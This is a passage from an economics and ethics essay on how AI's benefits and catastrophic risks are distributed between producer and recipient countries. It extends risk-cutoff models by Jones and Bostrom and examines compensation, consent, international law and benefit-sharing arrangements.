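These jobs matter out of proportion to their number because they are among the few good ones available. Knowledge-intensive services provided only 2 percent of jobs in Kenya but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have built up service exports in a region where youth unemployment in some countries exceeds 25 percent. If AI closes off service exports, a country loses the growth it expected from them as well as the jobs it already has.

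### Cheaper automation and worse terms of trade

Factories in poorer countries compete largely on low wages. They lose that advantage if robots in rich countries can do the same work more cheaply, even if nothing changes in the poorer country. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that this could end or reverse the progress poorer countries have made in catching up over recent decades. They worry about terms of trade, the amount of imports a country can buy with a given amount of exports. If AI reduces the world's need for labour and raw materials, countries that export them get less in return.

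New technology always makes it possible for everyone to be better off, because the same inputs produce more. But wages rise only if employers want more workers at the existing wage. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a government can tax the winners within its borders to compensate the losers. No institution does this between countries, so a whole nation can end up poorer.

Their simplest example is a country whose income comes from exporting natural resources. The world combines skilled labour and resources to make goods, and each earns a fixed share of the value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resources earn 20 percent of a world output of 100, and that AI then lowers their share to 15 percent while raising output to 110. Resource exporters' income falls from 20 to 16.5, even though the world is 10 percent richer. At the lower share, world output would have to rise by a third to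 keep their income at 20.

The opposite has happened with some resources so far. Korinek and Stiglitz wrote before the boom in data centres, which has increased demand for electricity, chips and minerals. According to the World Bank, goods used to build AI systems rose from about 13 percent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 percent by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these exports, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. Recipients' share is smaller because China is a producer country. Income from these exports would fall if investment in data centres slowed.

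Exchange rates might also help recipients. Cerutti and colleagues find that in services that do not cross borders, such as health care and education, AI raises productivity more in the United States than elsewhere. Those American services become cheaper, and the dollar loses some of its real value, especially against the currencies of poorer countries. This makes American exports cheaper for other countries. But the model leaves out the replacement of workers, so it cannot test Korinek and Stiglitz's main worry.

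Some recipient countries also supply labour to the companies that build AI. The World Bank cites a 2023 investigation that found Kenyan workers who labelled training data earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, compared with a minimum wage of about $1.20. A few large buyers can hire from a worldwide pool of workers, which keeps pay low. This income adds little to what these countries gain from AI.

### New output and transfers between countries

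Technology that replaces outsourced work usually makes the world richer and also moves money from one country to another. Suppose an American bank pays a centre in Manila $10 million a year to answer calls. An AI system then does the job with $2 million worth of chips, electricity and engineers a year, which saves the bank $8 million. If the Filipino workers move to jobs that produce $6 million a year, the Philippines loses $4 million. The world gains $4 million, which is the $6 million that the workers now produce elsewhere minus the $2 million that the AI system uses up. The other $4 million of the bank's saving is a transfer from the Philippines to the United States.

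The offset should include the full effect on people abroad, whether it comes from new output or from a transfer. In this example b_D is 8 and b_F is −4, so the benefit ratio is negative even though the world gains. Transfers to the United States cancel in the world total, but they should still be included because the American government counts them as a gain and so has a reason to go faster than the new output alone would justify. A transfer between recipient countries cancels in the foreign total, though it still matters to the country that loses.

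For the same reason, foreign sales are a poor measure of AI's benefit abroad. If a hospital in Peru pays $1,000 for a service worth $5,000 to it, Peru gains $4,000. The supplier gains the $1,000 minus its costs.

Even a modest transfer has a large effect on the ratio because it lowers the foreign gain and raises the domestic one. Suppose that AI could bring users gains of 100 units in the United States and 200 abroad, close to the division in the IMF study, and that Americans own all the suppliers. The income-based standard still requires a ratio of 2.85.

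| What suppliers keep | Gain in the United States | Gain abroad | Benefit ratio | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 200 | 2.0 | 70% |
| 2.2 percent, as Nordhaus estimated | 104 | 196 | 1.9 | 66% |
| Half, under the textbook monopoly | 175 | 50 | 0.3 | 10% |

In the monopoly case, the United States gets 25 units as users, 50 as profit at home and 100 as profit from abroad. High prices eliminate the remaining 75 units of possible gain. The current market is much closer to the second row, but the table shows why recipients have a strong interest in competition between suppliers. Lost export work would lower the offset further in every row. If foreigners lost another 20 units to Americans through cancelled contracts, the offset in the second row would fall from 66 to 50 percent.

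### Catching up or falling behind

The World Bank argues that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It expects cheap tools to ease the shortage of experts, as long as governments quickly improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions.

*The Next Great Divergence* (2026), by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) office for Asia and the Pacific, compares AI to the Industrial Revolution. In 1800 there was almost no income gap between regions, but by 1900 the industrial powers were far ahead. UNDP expects AI to widen the gap again unless governments intervene, because the countries best able to use it will gain the most and the least prepared will suffer most of the disruption.

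The World Bank and UNDP agree on more than their headlines suggest. The World Bank describes what could happen if governments act, while UNDP describes what will happen otherwise. The World Bank also thinks AI will probably increase inequality between countries. In its baseline scenario, the adoption gap between high-income countries and the rest grows from 24 to 46 percentage points by 2035.

The World Bank and UNDP differ partly over how quickly poor countries can build what AI needs. The World Bank places its hopes in small AI, which a country can use before it has good infrastructure. UNDP doubts that tools alone will achieve much. It cites One Laptop per Child, which delivered computers to schools without trained teachers, local lessons or reliable internet, so many went unused. Fewer than one in five rural residents of Asia and the Pacific can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet.

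The World Bank looks for gains mainly in services that poor countries lack, where a little expertise helps a lot. UNDP puts more weight on the AI industry itself, which is far more concentrated. China alone has nearly 70 percent of the world's AI patents, and six economies in the region account for more than 3,000 newly funded AI firms. A country without such firms can still benefit from cheap medical advice, but it will not earn their profits.

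The World Bank is reassured by the small share of jobs that AI could automate in developing countries. UNDP is more concerned about who holds those jobs and how little protection they have. In one sample, 4.7 percent of women's jobs were highly exposed to automation, compared with 2.4 percent of men's. UNDP also reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5 percent in recent years. Outsourcing firms hire young, educated workers, so a country that depends on outsourcing exports has more to lose than the national share of automatable jobs suggests.

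The same country could benefit from AI and lose export work to it. A mother in rural Bangladesh may get much better advice about her child's fever, which hardly registers in GDP, while the country's clothing factories lose orders to robots abroad. A country can also gain income from AI and still fall further behind richer ones. In the IMF study, low-income countries grow faster with AI than without it, but they lose ground to the United States because their 2.7 percent gain is half the American one.

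## How much risk a late-benefiting country would accept

A country that gains less from AI than the United States may still accept some risk to have it. The most risk it would accept is its risk cutoff. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculated this cutoff for a population that gets AI's benefits immediately. The same method works for a country that gets only part of the benefits, and gets them later.

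### The cutoff when benefits arrive at once

Jones considers an AI technology that raises growth in consumption per person from 2 to 10 percent a year but has a one-time probability, δ, of killing everyone. Adopting it raises expected welfare as long as

(1 − δ) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

The cutoff, δ*, is the value of δ that makes the two sides equal. Welfare means well-being summed over all future years, with later years counting for less. If AI doubled welfare, the cutoff would be 50 percent.

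The result depends heavily on how much extra consumption improves a life that is already comfortable. Economists use γ to measure how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person gets richer. Logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, has γ = 1. A higher γ also means stronger risk aversion.

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times annual consumption. On a scale where that life scores 6 a year, the ceiling for γ = 2 is 7. Even infinite consumption could raise well-being by only a sixth, so it would not justify much risk of ending that life.

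| Risk aversion | Cutoff if AI only raises growth | Cutoff if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01, almost logarithmic | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Better health raises the cutoff so much because years of life, unlike consumption, do not lose value as people get richer. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer values a cure as much as protection from an equal risk of death from AI. But halving death rates is a strong assumption, since it raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200.

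Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives rounded cutoffs from the version of the model published in 2024: 33 percent with logarithmic utility, 2 percent or less when γ is 2 or 3, and about 25 percent if AI also halves death rates. The 2023 working paper gives a higher cutoff, 4.9 percent, for γ = 2, and the calculations below use that paper's assumptions.

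The logarithmic result is sensitive to small changes in the assumed risk. In a simpler version of the model, society chooses how many years to run the AI, and each year brings 10 percent growth and some chance of extinction. At a 1 percent chance per year, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and has a one in three chance of killing everyone. At 2 percent, the best choice is never to switch the AI on. Logarithmic utility also implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and most economists who study such questions use a γ above 1, so the 35 percent figure is best read as the high end of the range.

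### Adding a lag and a partial benefit

Suppose a country faces the whole risk from the start but gets only a fraction f of the extra growth, and only after L years. The following illustration extends the model and is not part of Jones's paper. It uses logarithmic utility and a discount rate, r, of 2 percent, which covers impatience and the ordinary chance of dying.

U0 = 6/r + 0.02/r² = 300 + 50 = 350

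G = f × 0.08 × e^(−rL)/r²

δ* = G/(U0 + G)

U0 is welfare without AI, which is the value of being alive at today's level of consumption plus the value of ordinary 2 percent growth. G is the welfare that AI adds. For a country that gets all of AI's benefits at once, G is 200 and the cutoff is 200/550, or 36 percent. If the country gets half the extra growth after 20 years, G falls to 67 and the cutoff to 16 percent.

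The table also shows results for γ = 2, first with growth alone and then with lower death rates. In the last column, the full benefit halves death rates and half the benefit lowers them by a quarter, after the same lag as the growth.

| What the country gets | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 | γ = 2, with lower death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full benefit at once | 36% | 4.9% | 29% |
| Full benefit after 20 years | 28% | 2.3% | 21% |
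| Half the benefit after 20 years | 16% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Half the benefit after 40 years | 11% | 0.8% | 7% |

With logarithmic utility, losing half the benefit lowers the cutoff as much as a 35-year lag does. This agrees with the history of earlier technologies, where low use came to matter more than late arrival. With γ = 2, the lag matters more because a country that waits 20 years for AI will have grown by about half, and the extra consumption does less good once the country is richer.

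A producer country would accept risks between its own cutoff and that of a late recipient, while the recipient would refuse them. If γ is 2 and AI does nothing for health, a 3 percent risk is in this range. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones (2025) cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Both countries would accept a 5 percent risk under logarithmic utility, and both would refuse it if γ were 2 and AI only raised growth. If AI also lowered death rates, both would accept 5 percent, but only the producer would accept 15 percent. The choice of γ and the effect on health therefore matter more than the lag.

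### Where the calculation breaks down

The largest weakness is the assumption that growth stays at 10 percent forever. For a country that gets the full benefit immediately, nearly three quarters of the gain comes more than 50 years from now, when its people would be about 150 times richer. If the extra growth lasted only 20 years, the cutoff under logarithmic utility would fall from 36 to 16 percent for that country, and from 16 to 6 percent for a country that got half the benefit 20 years later.

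Conventional forecasts imply far lower cutoffs. If the gains in the IMF study's high scenario lasted forever, the cutoff would be about 0.7 percent for the United States and 0.3 percent for low-income countries, even with logarithmic utility. Someone who expects AI to have ordinary economic effects should therefore accept very little extinction risk for the sake of income. But they may also think AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe.

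A fixed f is also unrealistic over long periods. A recipient with half the extra growth would grow 6 percent a year instead of the producer's 10, and after 50 years the producer's lead would have grown more than sevenfold. If the recipient eventually grew as fast as the producer, its cutoff after a 20-year lag would be between 16 and 28 percent. Extra income may also be worth more to poor people. For a country with an eighth of American consumption, logarithmic utility raises the cutoff for half the benefit after 20 years from 16 to 21 percent.

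The model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse, since it also ends everything that later generations would have done. If AI only makes people richer, the cutoff falls towards zero as the discount rate falls and the future gets more weight. If AI also halves death rates, the cutoff can instead rise above 90 percent, because every future generation would live longer too.

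Finally, a cutoff doesn't account for the possibility that a country could pay to reduce the risk. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones concludes from figures like these that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most cases, even if Americans care only about themselves. In about a third of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Safety work protects people in every country, so counting the benefit to foreigners would justify spending more. So a risk below a country's cutoff may still be far higher than it needs to be.

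### When the benefit is a much longer life

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might develop treatments for most of what kills them, including ageing.

Bostrom's simplest model assumes that the average person now alive has 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as

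(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent. If the treatments added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

Later models in the paper allow for waiting. Delay gives safety researchers more time, but some people die before the treatments exist. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about eight months. Discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the wait to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately, and if extra years lose some of their value as lives get longer, it is best to wait about a year. Starting from a 50 percent risk, the same four models give waits of seven to eleven years.

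These waits are probably too short, because the model exaggerates how many people die during a delay. It gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to only 0.76 percent of the world's people a year, since most deaths come late in life. With a realistic death rate, the best wait in the first example would be roughly nine years instead of eight months.

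Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a working system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until artificial general intelligence exists, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Binder (2021) found in an earlier model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept more. The second finding is worrying if a few such actors decide for everyone.

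### Who receives the treatments

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for speed. People who are poor or sick have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success, and people who are old or sick may die during a delay. Although poor countries have younger populations, their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries because their life expectancy is shorter.

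This argument works only if poor people get the treatments. In every model in the paper, everyone alive at launch gets them. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he treats this as outside the paper's scope. He also says that medical advances need long trials and then more time to reach people worldwide, but he applies this only to advances made before superintelligence.

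A lag can be added to the formula. With a 3 percent discount rate and no change in the quality of life, the cutoff is 44 percent if everyone gets the treatments at once. It falls to 21 percent if everyone in a country gets them after 20 years, and to 12 percent if only half the people there ever do. Without discounting, a 20-year lag lowers the cutoff only from 97 to 95 percent, because 20 years is short compared with a life of 1,400 years. But if only one person in a hundred gets the treatments after 20 years, the cutoff falls to 17 percent.

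These figures average over the whole country. For the people who would never get the treatments, no risk is worth taking for them.

### Objections and replies

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter questioned the assumption that everyone would live longer, listing obstacles to the spread of life-extending treatments such as capture by elites, the exclusion of some countries and slow diffusion. If the treatments reached only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires and let them live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. Bostrom did not answer this comment. In reply to another, he conceded that expensive longevity treatments developed without superintelligence would be unlikely to have much effect worldwide. The same would be true of expensive treatments that a superintelligence developed.

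Several critics objected that the paper counts only people alive now. Bostrom replied that this approach is one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately, though he does not consider it correct all things considered. His earlier work gave great weight to future generations. His reply is a fair defence of the method, but it means the paper's waiting times are not advice about what to do.

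One commenter tested how much a little concern for later generations would change the results. In the example with a 20 percent starting risk, people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them should wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent. In this model, a long delay loses little compared with the size of the gain, so the case for hurrying is weaker than the 97 percent figure suggests.

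Another commenter pointed out that the simplest model does not distinguish between a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a plan certain to kill 97 percent of people for the benefit of the rest. Bostrom answered that the figure shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be wrong for other reasons. The example still matters for recipient countries, because an average can rise a great deal while most people lose, and a model that contains only an average does not show when this happens.

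Other commenters argued that people could live much longer without superintelligence, through ordinary medical research or narrower AI. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify waiting longer but said it had been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and gave this as another reason to pause as late as possible.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. If he is right, a cutoff calculated from life expectancy overstates the risk that any country's population would knowingly accept. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

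### What a delay at the frontier costs abroad

A government usually decides only whether to delay the next AI system somewhat, and neither Jones nor Bostrom estimates how much such a delay would harm people in countries that benefit late. The harm depends on which benefits they are waiting for.

A country may lose less from a delay in an AI system if it still lacks something it needs to use that system. Suppose a school district will get reliable internet in 2031, and developers will have a tutoring model that works well in the local language in 2029. If the model slips by a year, pupils lose nothing, but if it slips by three years, to 2032, they lose one year. The district loses only the part of the delay beyond the two years it would have waited for the internet anyway.

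Electricity and basic schooling fit this pattern, since a country can build power lines and teach reading before a particular AI model exists. Staff training fits it less well, because nurses can learn to use a computer in advance but cannot practise with a diagnostic tool that doesn't exist yet.

Slow procurement makes a delay less harmful in some cases but not in others. If a health ministry has a backlog of good tools to assess, it can work through the others while it waits for a late one, so the delay does little harm. But if the ministry buys equipment only once every four years, a six-month delay has a one in eight chance of making the tool miss the next purchase, and patients would then wait another four years for it. The average loss is six months, the same as the delay.

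Delaying frontier AI would have almost no effect on small tools that already work, such as monsoon forecasts and software that reads chest X-rays. In the field trials, ignored warnings and a lack of local information limited the benefits more than the age of the model did. Countries could use a pause of several years to put such tools into more clinics and schools.

The pause would still do some harm, since a year's delay at the frontier could eventually delay the best small models by a year. People who already have electricity, internet access and skills would notice this most. A delay to the first model that handled Korean well, for example, would have made South Koreans wait just as long for its benefits, but would have made almost no difference in a village without electricity. Because other obstacles already hold them back, the poorest countries may lose less from a short pause than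 middle-income countries would.

This applies only to a pause in building more capable systems. Bostrom lists badly designed regulation that slows useful applications and leaves the real risks in place as one way a pause could go wrong. If such rules also held up AI tools that read X-rays, patients would have to wait out the whole delay.

Most of the wait for a new medicine abroad begins only after its discovery, since nobody can test, register or buy a drug that does not yet exist. If the discovery is delayed, patients abroad therefore get the drug later by the same amount, even when the wait after discovery is long.

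It is less clear how many drugs a pause would delay. Much AI drug discovery uses specialised chemistry and biology models, which a pause in general-purpose frontier systems need not affect. Patients also lose less in countries that many new drugs never reach. If only half of new drugs ever reach a country, a year's delay in discovery means its patients lose an average of six months of access per new drug. But if a future frontier system could find cures that existing tools could not, a pause would delay those cures by its full length for patients in every country.

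### How much safety would justify a year's delay

The extended version of Jones's model can also show how much a one-year delay would have to reduce AI risk for a country to want the delay. The table assumes that the initial risk is small and that the timing of the recipient's benefits depends only on when the technology is ready, so a one-year delay postpones those benefits by a full year.

| Assumptions | Full benefit at once | Half the benefit after 20 years |
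|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| γ = 2 | 0.2 points | 0.07 points |
| γ = 2, with lower death rates | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

The figures are percentage-point reductions in the probability of catastrophe. Under logarithmic utility, for example, a producer country would want a year's delay if it lowered the risk from 5 percent to below 4.3 percent, while the late recipient would want it if the risk fell below 4.7 percent. In each row, the recipient needs less than half as much extra safety as the producer. Where a lack of electricity or schooling would have delayed the benefits anyway, the recipient would accept the delay for almost any reduction in risk.

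A delay also has to be temporary. Bostrom warns that a pause could become a permanent ban, or move development to less careful countries. With logarithmic utility, a 2 percent chance that a one-year pause becomes permanent reduces a country's expected utility as much as the one-year delay does, however late its benefits would have come. If development moved elsewhere, recipient countries might wait longer for the benefits and face greater risk.

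## Whether shared benefits can compensate for imposed risk

A risk cutoff describes the risk a country would accept if someone asked it. Producer countries do not ask. They impose the risk, and the benefits abroad may go to different people from those who lose by it. Someone who says that AI's benefits make up for its risks could mean any of three things:

- Total compensation: the benefits abroad add up to more than the expected harm abroad. This is what an offset above 100 percent means.
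- Potential compensation: the people who gain could pay the people who lose enough to leave nobody worse off, whether or not they do so. Economists call this the Kaldor–Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed it in 1939.
- Actual compensation: each exposed person is in fact better off in expectation.

Suppose 100 people live outside the producer country, 20 in rich countries and 80 in poor ones. One more step towards speed imposes 1 unit of expected harm on each of them. It brings 10 units of benefit to each person in the rich countries and half a unit to each person in the poor ones.

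| | People | Benefit each | Expected harm each | Net effect each | Net effect each if the rich countries paid 60 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich recipient countries | 20 | 10 | 1 | +9 | +6 |
| Poor recipient countries | 80 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

Benefits abroad total 240 units and harm totals 100, so the offset is 240 percent. As the last column shows, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But unless they actually do so, four out of five people are worse off.

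### The fair-share argument

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that people who have to share a risk have a claim to some of the benefits. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds superintelligence, she faces the same danger of extinction as everyone else, though she neither joined nor agreed to the project. Fairness therefore requires that she get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

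The Risk Compensation Principle holds that policymakers should consider arranging payment for people whom others put at risk, even if no harm follows. Victims can ordinarily sue after an accident, but that does not help if the victim is dead or the company cannot pay, and both would be likely after an AI catastrophe.

A developer that had to pay for every risk it imposed, but got no credit for the good it did to outsiders, would do too little. Bostrom and colleagues warn that this could produce worse incentives than ignoring both the risks and the benefits. It is the same error to count the harms AI does to foreigners but not the benefits they receive.

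The argument will not persuade someone who cares nothing for fairness, but they offer two others that might. The first is that as long as nobody knows who will build superintelligence, everyone has a selfish reason to agree to share the proceeds, much as people buy insurance. That reason has weakened since they wrote, because American and Chinese companies are now so far ahead. The second is that sharing could become very cheap. They imagine an economy so large that 5 percent of world output would give every person $40,000 a year. Output would have to grow to about 56 times its 2025 level, but a government that rich would need only a little generosity to end world poverty. This second argument doesn't apply if AI raises output by only a few percent.

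It is unclear what a commensurate share would be. Bostrom and colleagues ask only that everyone get some share, and a free chatbot would meet that requirement. Actually compensating people for the risk is harder. In the model behind the risk cutoffs, suppose everyone faces a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction, after which the survivors' consumption rises permanently. With logarithmic utility, consumption has to rise by 7 percent to leave a person no worse off in expectation, or by 11 percent if the rise begins 20 years later. With γ = 2, the figures are 15 and 41 percent.

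Paying people in advance would be expensive even for a small risk. If a life is worth $10 million, as American agencies assume, a one in 10,000 chance of death is worth $1,000. Paying that to everyone outside the United States would cost $7.9 trillion. If the value of a life instead falls in proportion to income, the average payment would be $123 and the total about $970 billion. A monetary test of potential compensation would normally use the smaller sum, since it is based on what people would accept. The same risk then appears to cost about one-eighth as much because the people who bear it are poorer.

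People may also have a claim to AI's benefits that is independent of risk. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts obstetric forceps, which a family of London surgeons kept secret for more than three generations while mothers and babies died who might have lived, with the three-point seat belt, which Volvo let every carmaker use without paying royalties. The paper gives five grounds for holding that everyone should benefit materially from advanced technology: human rights, the duty to do good when possible, the unfairness of letting the luck of birth decide, inventors' reliance on knowledge from all over the world, and the injustice of existing economic rules. Not every ground covers every case. For example, the argument from human rights loses its force once people's basic needs are met.

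If a girl in Azerbaijan already has a claim to the medicines AI makes possible, giving them to her would meet that claim but would not compensate her for the risk AI imposes on her. Similarly, a driver who injures a pedestrian does not compensate him by repaying money the driver already owed him. The prior claim affects what AI producers owe the girl, but not whether she is better off in expectation, which depends only on what she receives and what she risks.

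### A right not to be put at risk

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) starts from each person's moral right not to be exposed to risk, rather than from total risks and benefits. Other considerations can override this right. If it were absolute, it would rule out most of ordinary life, since every driver puts others in danger. Hansson argues that the right is overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage. Road traffic can qualify, because people who risk being hit also get to travel and receive goods by road.

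An offset of 240 percent would not satisfy this condition for the 80 people in the example who lose. Frontier AI risk is also not mutual in the way road traffic risk is, because recipient countries impose almost none of it on the producers.

A defender of the producers could reply that AI is part of a wider system in which countries expose each other to pollution and disease but also get each other's vaccines and crop varieties. A farmer in Malawi may be better off in a world that tolerates risky innovation, even if a particular innovation brings the farmer little. This is a good argument for accepting risks that people can survive, because later gains can make up for earlier losses. It is weaker for extinction, which rules out later gains. It also depends on the wider system having been fair to Malawi, which many people would dispute.

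Hansson's condition does not give a number. Steigleder remarks in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights are still only philosophical sketches.

Seana Shiffrin raised a different doubt in 1999, in a paper about whether parents can wrong a child by creating it. MIT OpenCourseWare's student handout, *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, introduces the problem through a boy who could not have been born without his painful condition, which makes it hard to say whether anyone has harmed him. Shiffrin argues that harms and benefits are not simply opposite ends of one scale. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to pull him from a burning car, but nobody may break it to give him a better memory, even if he would gain more from the memory than he lost through the injury. Shiffrin calls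 the better memory a pure benefit, meaning a good that does not prevent or remove a harm.

In Shiffrin's best-known case, a rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of an island but has no way to talk to them, so he drops gold from a plane. Some of it hits one islander and breaks his arm, but he also gets a fortune. The islander may be better off overall, yet it seems the rich man still owes him an apology and should pay for the doctor.

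This distinction most weakens the case for imposing AI risk when the benefits make comfortable people richer. A malaria drug prevents death, so it is not a pure benefit. Much of what AI could do for poor countries would also prevent serious harm, which gives producers a stronger case there than in Germany or Japan, provided the benefits arrive. But the rescuer acts without consent only because the man in the car is unconscious, whereas governments and their citizens can say whether they consent.

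One reply is that a risk is not yet a harm. The broken arm on the island was an actual injury, whereas most people exposed to a small risk are never harmed by it. If every slight risk needed consent, nobody could drive, and Shiffrin's view needs something like Hansson's condition to avoid that result. Another reply is that people don't consent to a delay either, and some will die waiting for a cure. On Shiffrin's view, failing to help these people would be less serious than injuring someone. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter would see no difference and would go back to comparing totals.

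### Whose benefits count in international law

Lawyers have faced the same problem with chemical plants and nuclear reactors near borders. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on lawful activities that could cause significant harm in another country. The articles cover a low probability of disaster as well as a high probability of lesser harm, which fits frontier AI. But they apply only to harm that comes through an activity's physical consequences, so an engineered disease would qualify, while lost export contracts would not and stolen data might not.

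A country that plans a hazardous activity has to assess the risk, notify the countries it might harm and consult them about prevention. According to the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), those countries have a right to help design the safeguards but not to veto the activity. If the talks fail, the country of origin can go ahead as long as it takes the other countries' interests into account. The Commission preferred prevention to compensation because money often cannot restore what people had before an accident.

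Article 10 of the International Law Commission's final text, *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), sets out how countries should strike a fair balance. Paragraph (b) compares the activity's social, economic and technical advantages for the country of origin with the potential harm to the country at risk (b_D against h_F in the notation of the offset test). Other factors include the degree of risk, the cost of prevention and the available alternatives.

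Benefits to the country at risk, b_F, do not appear in that comparison. Leaving them out makes sense for a chemical plant, which usually endangers its neighbours and brings them little benefit. For AI, the omission would give odd results if paragraph (b) were the only test. Suppose the United States has reached the point where its own benefit and harm are equal, and the harm ratio is 23. The next step would fail the test even if it brought people abroad 30 units of benefit for every unit at home. But the factors in Article 10 are only examples, and countries have to consider everything relevant. A producer could therefore cite its models' benefits abroad, and a recipient could reply that it has received few of them.

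The articles on preventing transboundary harm are not a treaty, and the United Nations General Assembly only took note of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). The basic duty to prevent serious harm across borders has a stronger legal basis, because the International Court of Justice recognised a duty of this kind for the environment in 1996. But that duty only requires a country to take care, and a country that has done so owes no payment for the risk that remains.

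### Optimism is not consent

People in several developing countries are much more positive about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of respondents in China, 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands. Income does not fully explain these differences, because attitudes also vary among rich countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans.

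Ipsos asked about products and services, not about the chance that a future system would cause a catastrophe, so producer countries can't treat these answers as permission to impose that risk. An Indonesian teacher who likes chatbots may still want developers to test the next model for another three months. Ipsos also surveys people online, so its respondents in poorer countries are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. In Pew's survey, about half of Americans had heard a lot about AI, but only 14 percent of Indians and 12 percent of Kenyans had.

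Consent requires that people know what they are agreeing to and can refuse. Nobody has offered Indonesians a choice about frontier development in California. If people have the kind of right Hansson describes, the 80 percent who are optimistic could not waive it for the other 20 percent, even if Indonesians were offered that choice. Similarly, the worried answers from the Netherlands do not show that people there would turn down AI's benefits to avoid its risks.

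Unanimous consent is impossible for any policy that affects eight billion people, including a pause. A more practical standard would be agreement by governments representing most of the people exposed, once those governments have seen an honest estimate of the risk. Such an agreement would probably include terms for sharing the benefits.

### Ways to share the gains

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefits that spread through the market from benefits that someone deliberately shares. The most detailed survey of deliberate sharing is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It divides the options into sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and money.

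Whether an arrangement can compensate people for risk depends on when they receive the benefits and whether anyone can enforce a promise of later payment. Timing matters because people killed in a catastrophe can benefit only from what they received beforehand.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers it | Does it help before the risk? | Can recipients enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
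| Cheaper access to models | Developers or governments | People who can get online | A decision on prices or subsidies | Yes, for existing models | Only with a contract |
| Shared computing power | Producer governments or donors | Researchers, firms and ministries | A grant or loan | Yes | They can keep chips already delivered |
| Windfall pledge | AI companies | Potentially everyone | Profits above a very high threshold | No | Only if binding from the start |
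| Aid from taxes on AI profits | Taxpayers in producer countries | Governments or households | An annual budget | It could | No |
| Foreign share ownership | The people who buy the shares | Shareholders | Dividends or a higher share price | Partly | Through the host country's courts |

### Access to models and computing power

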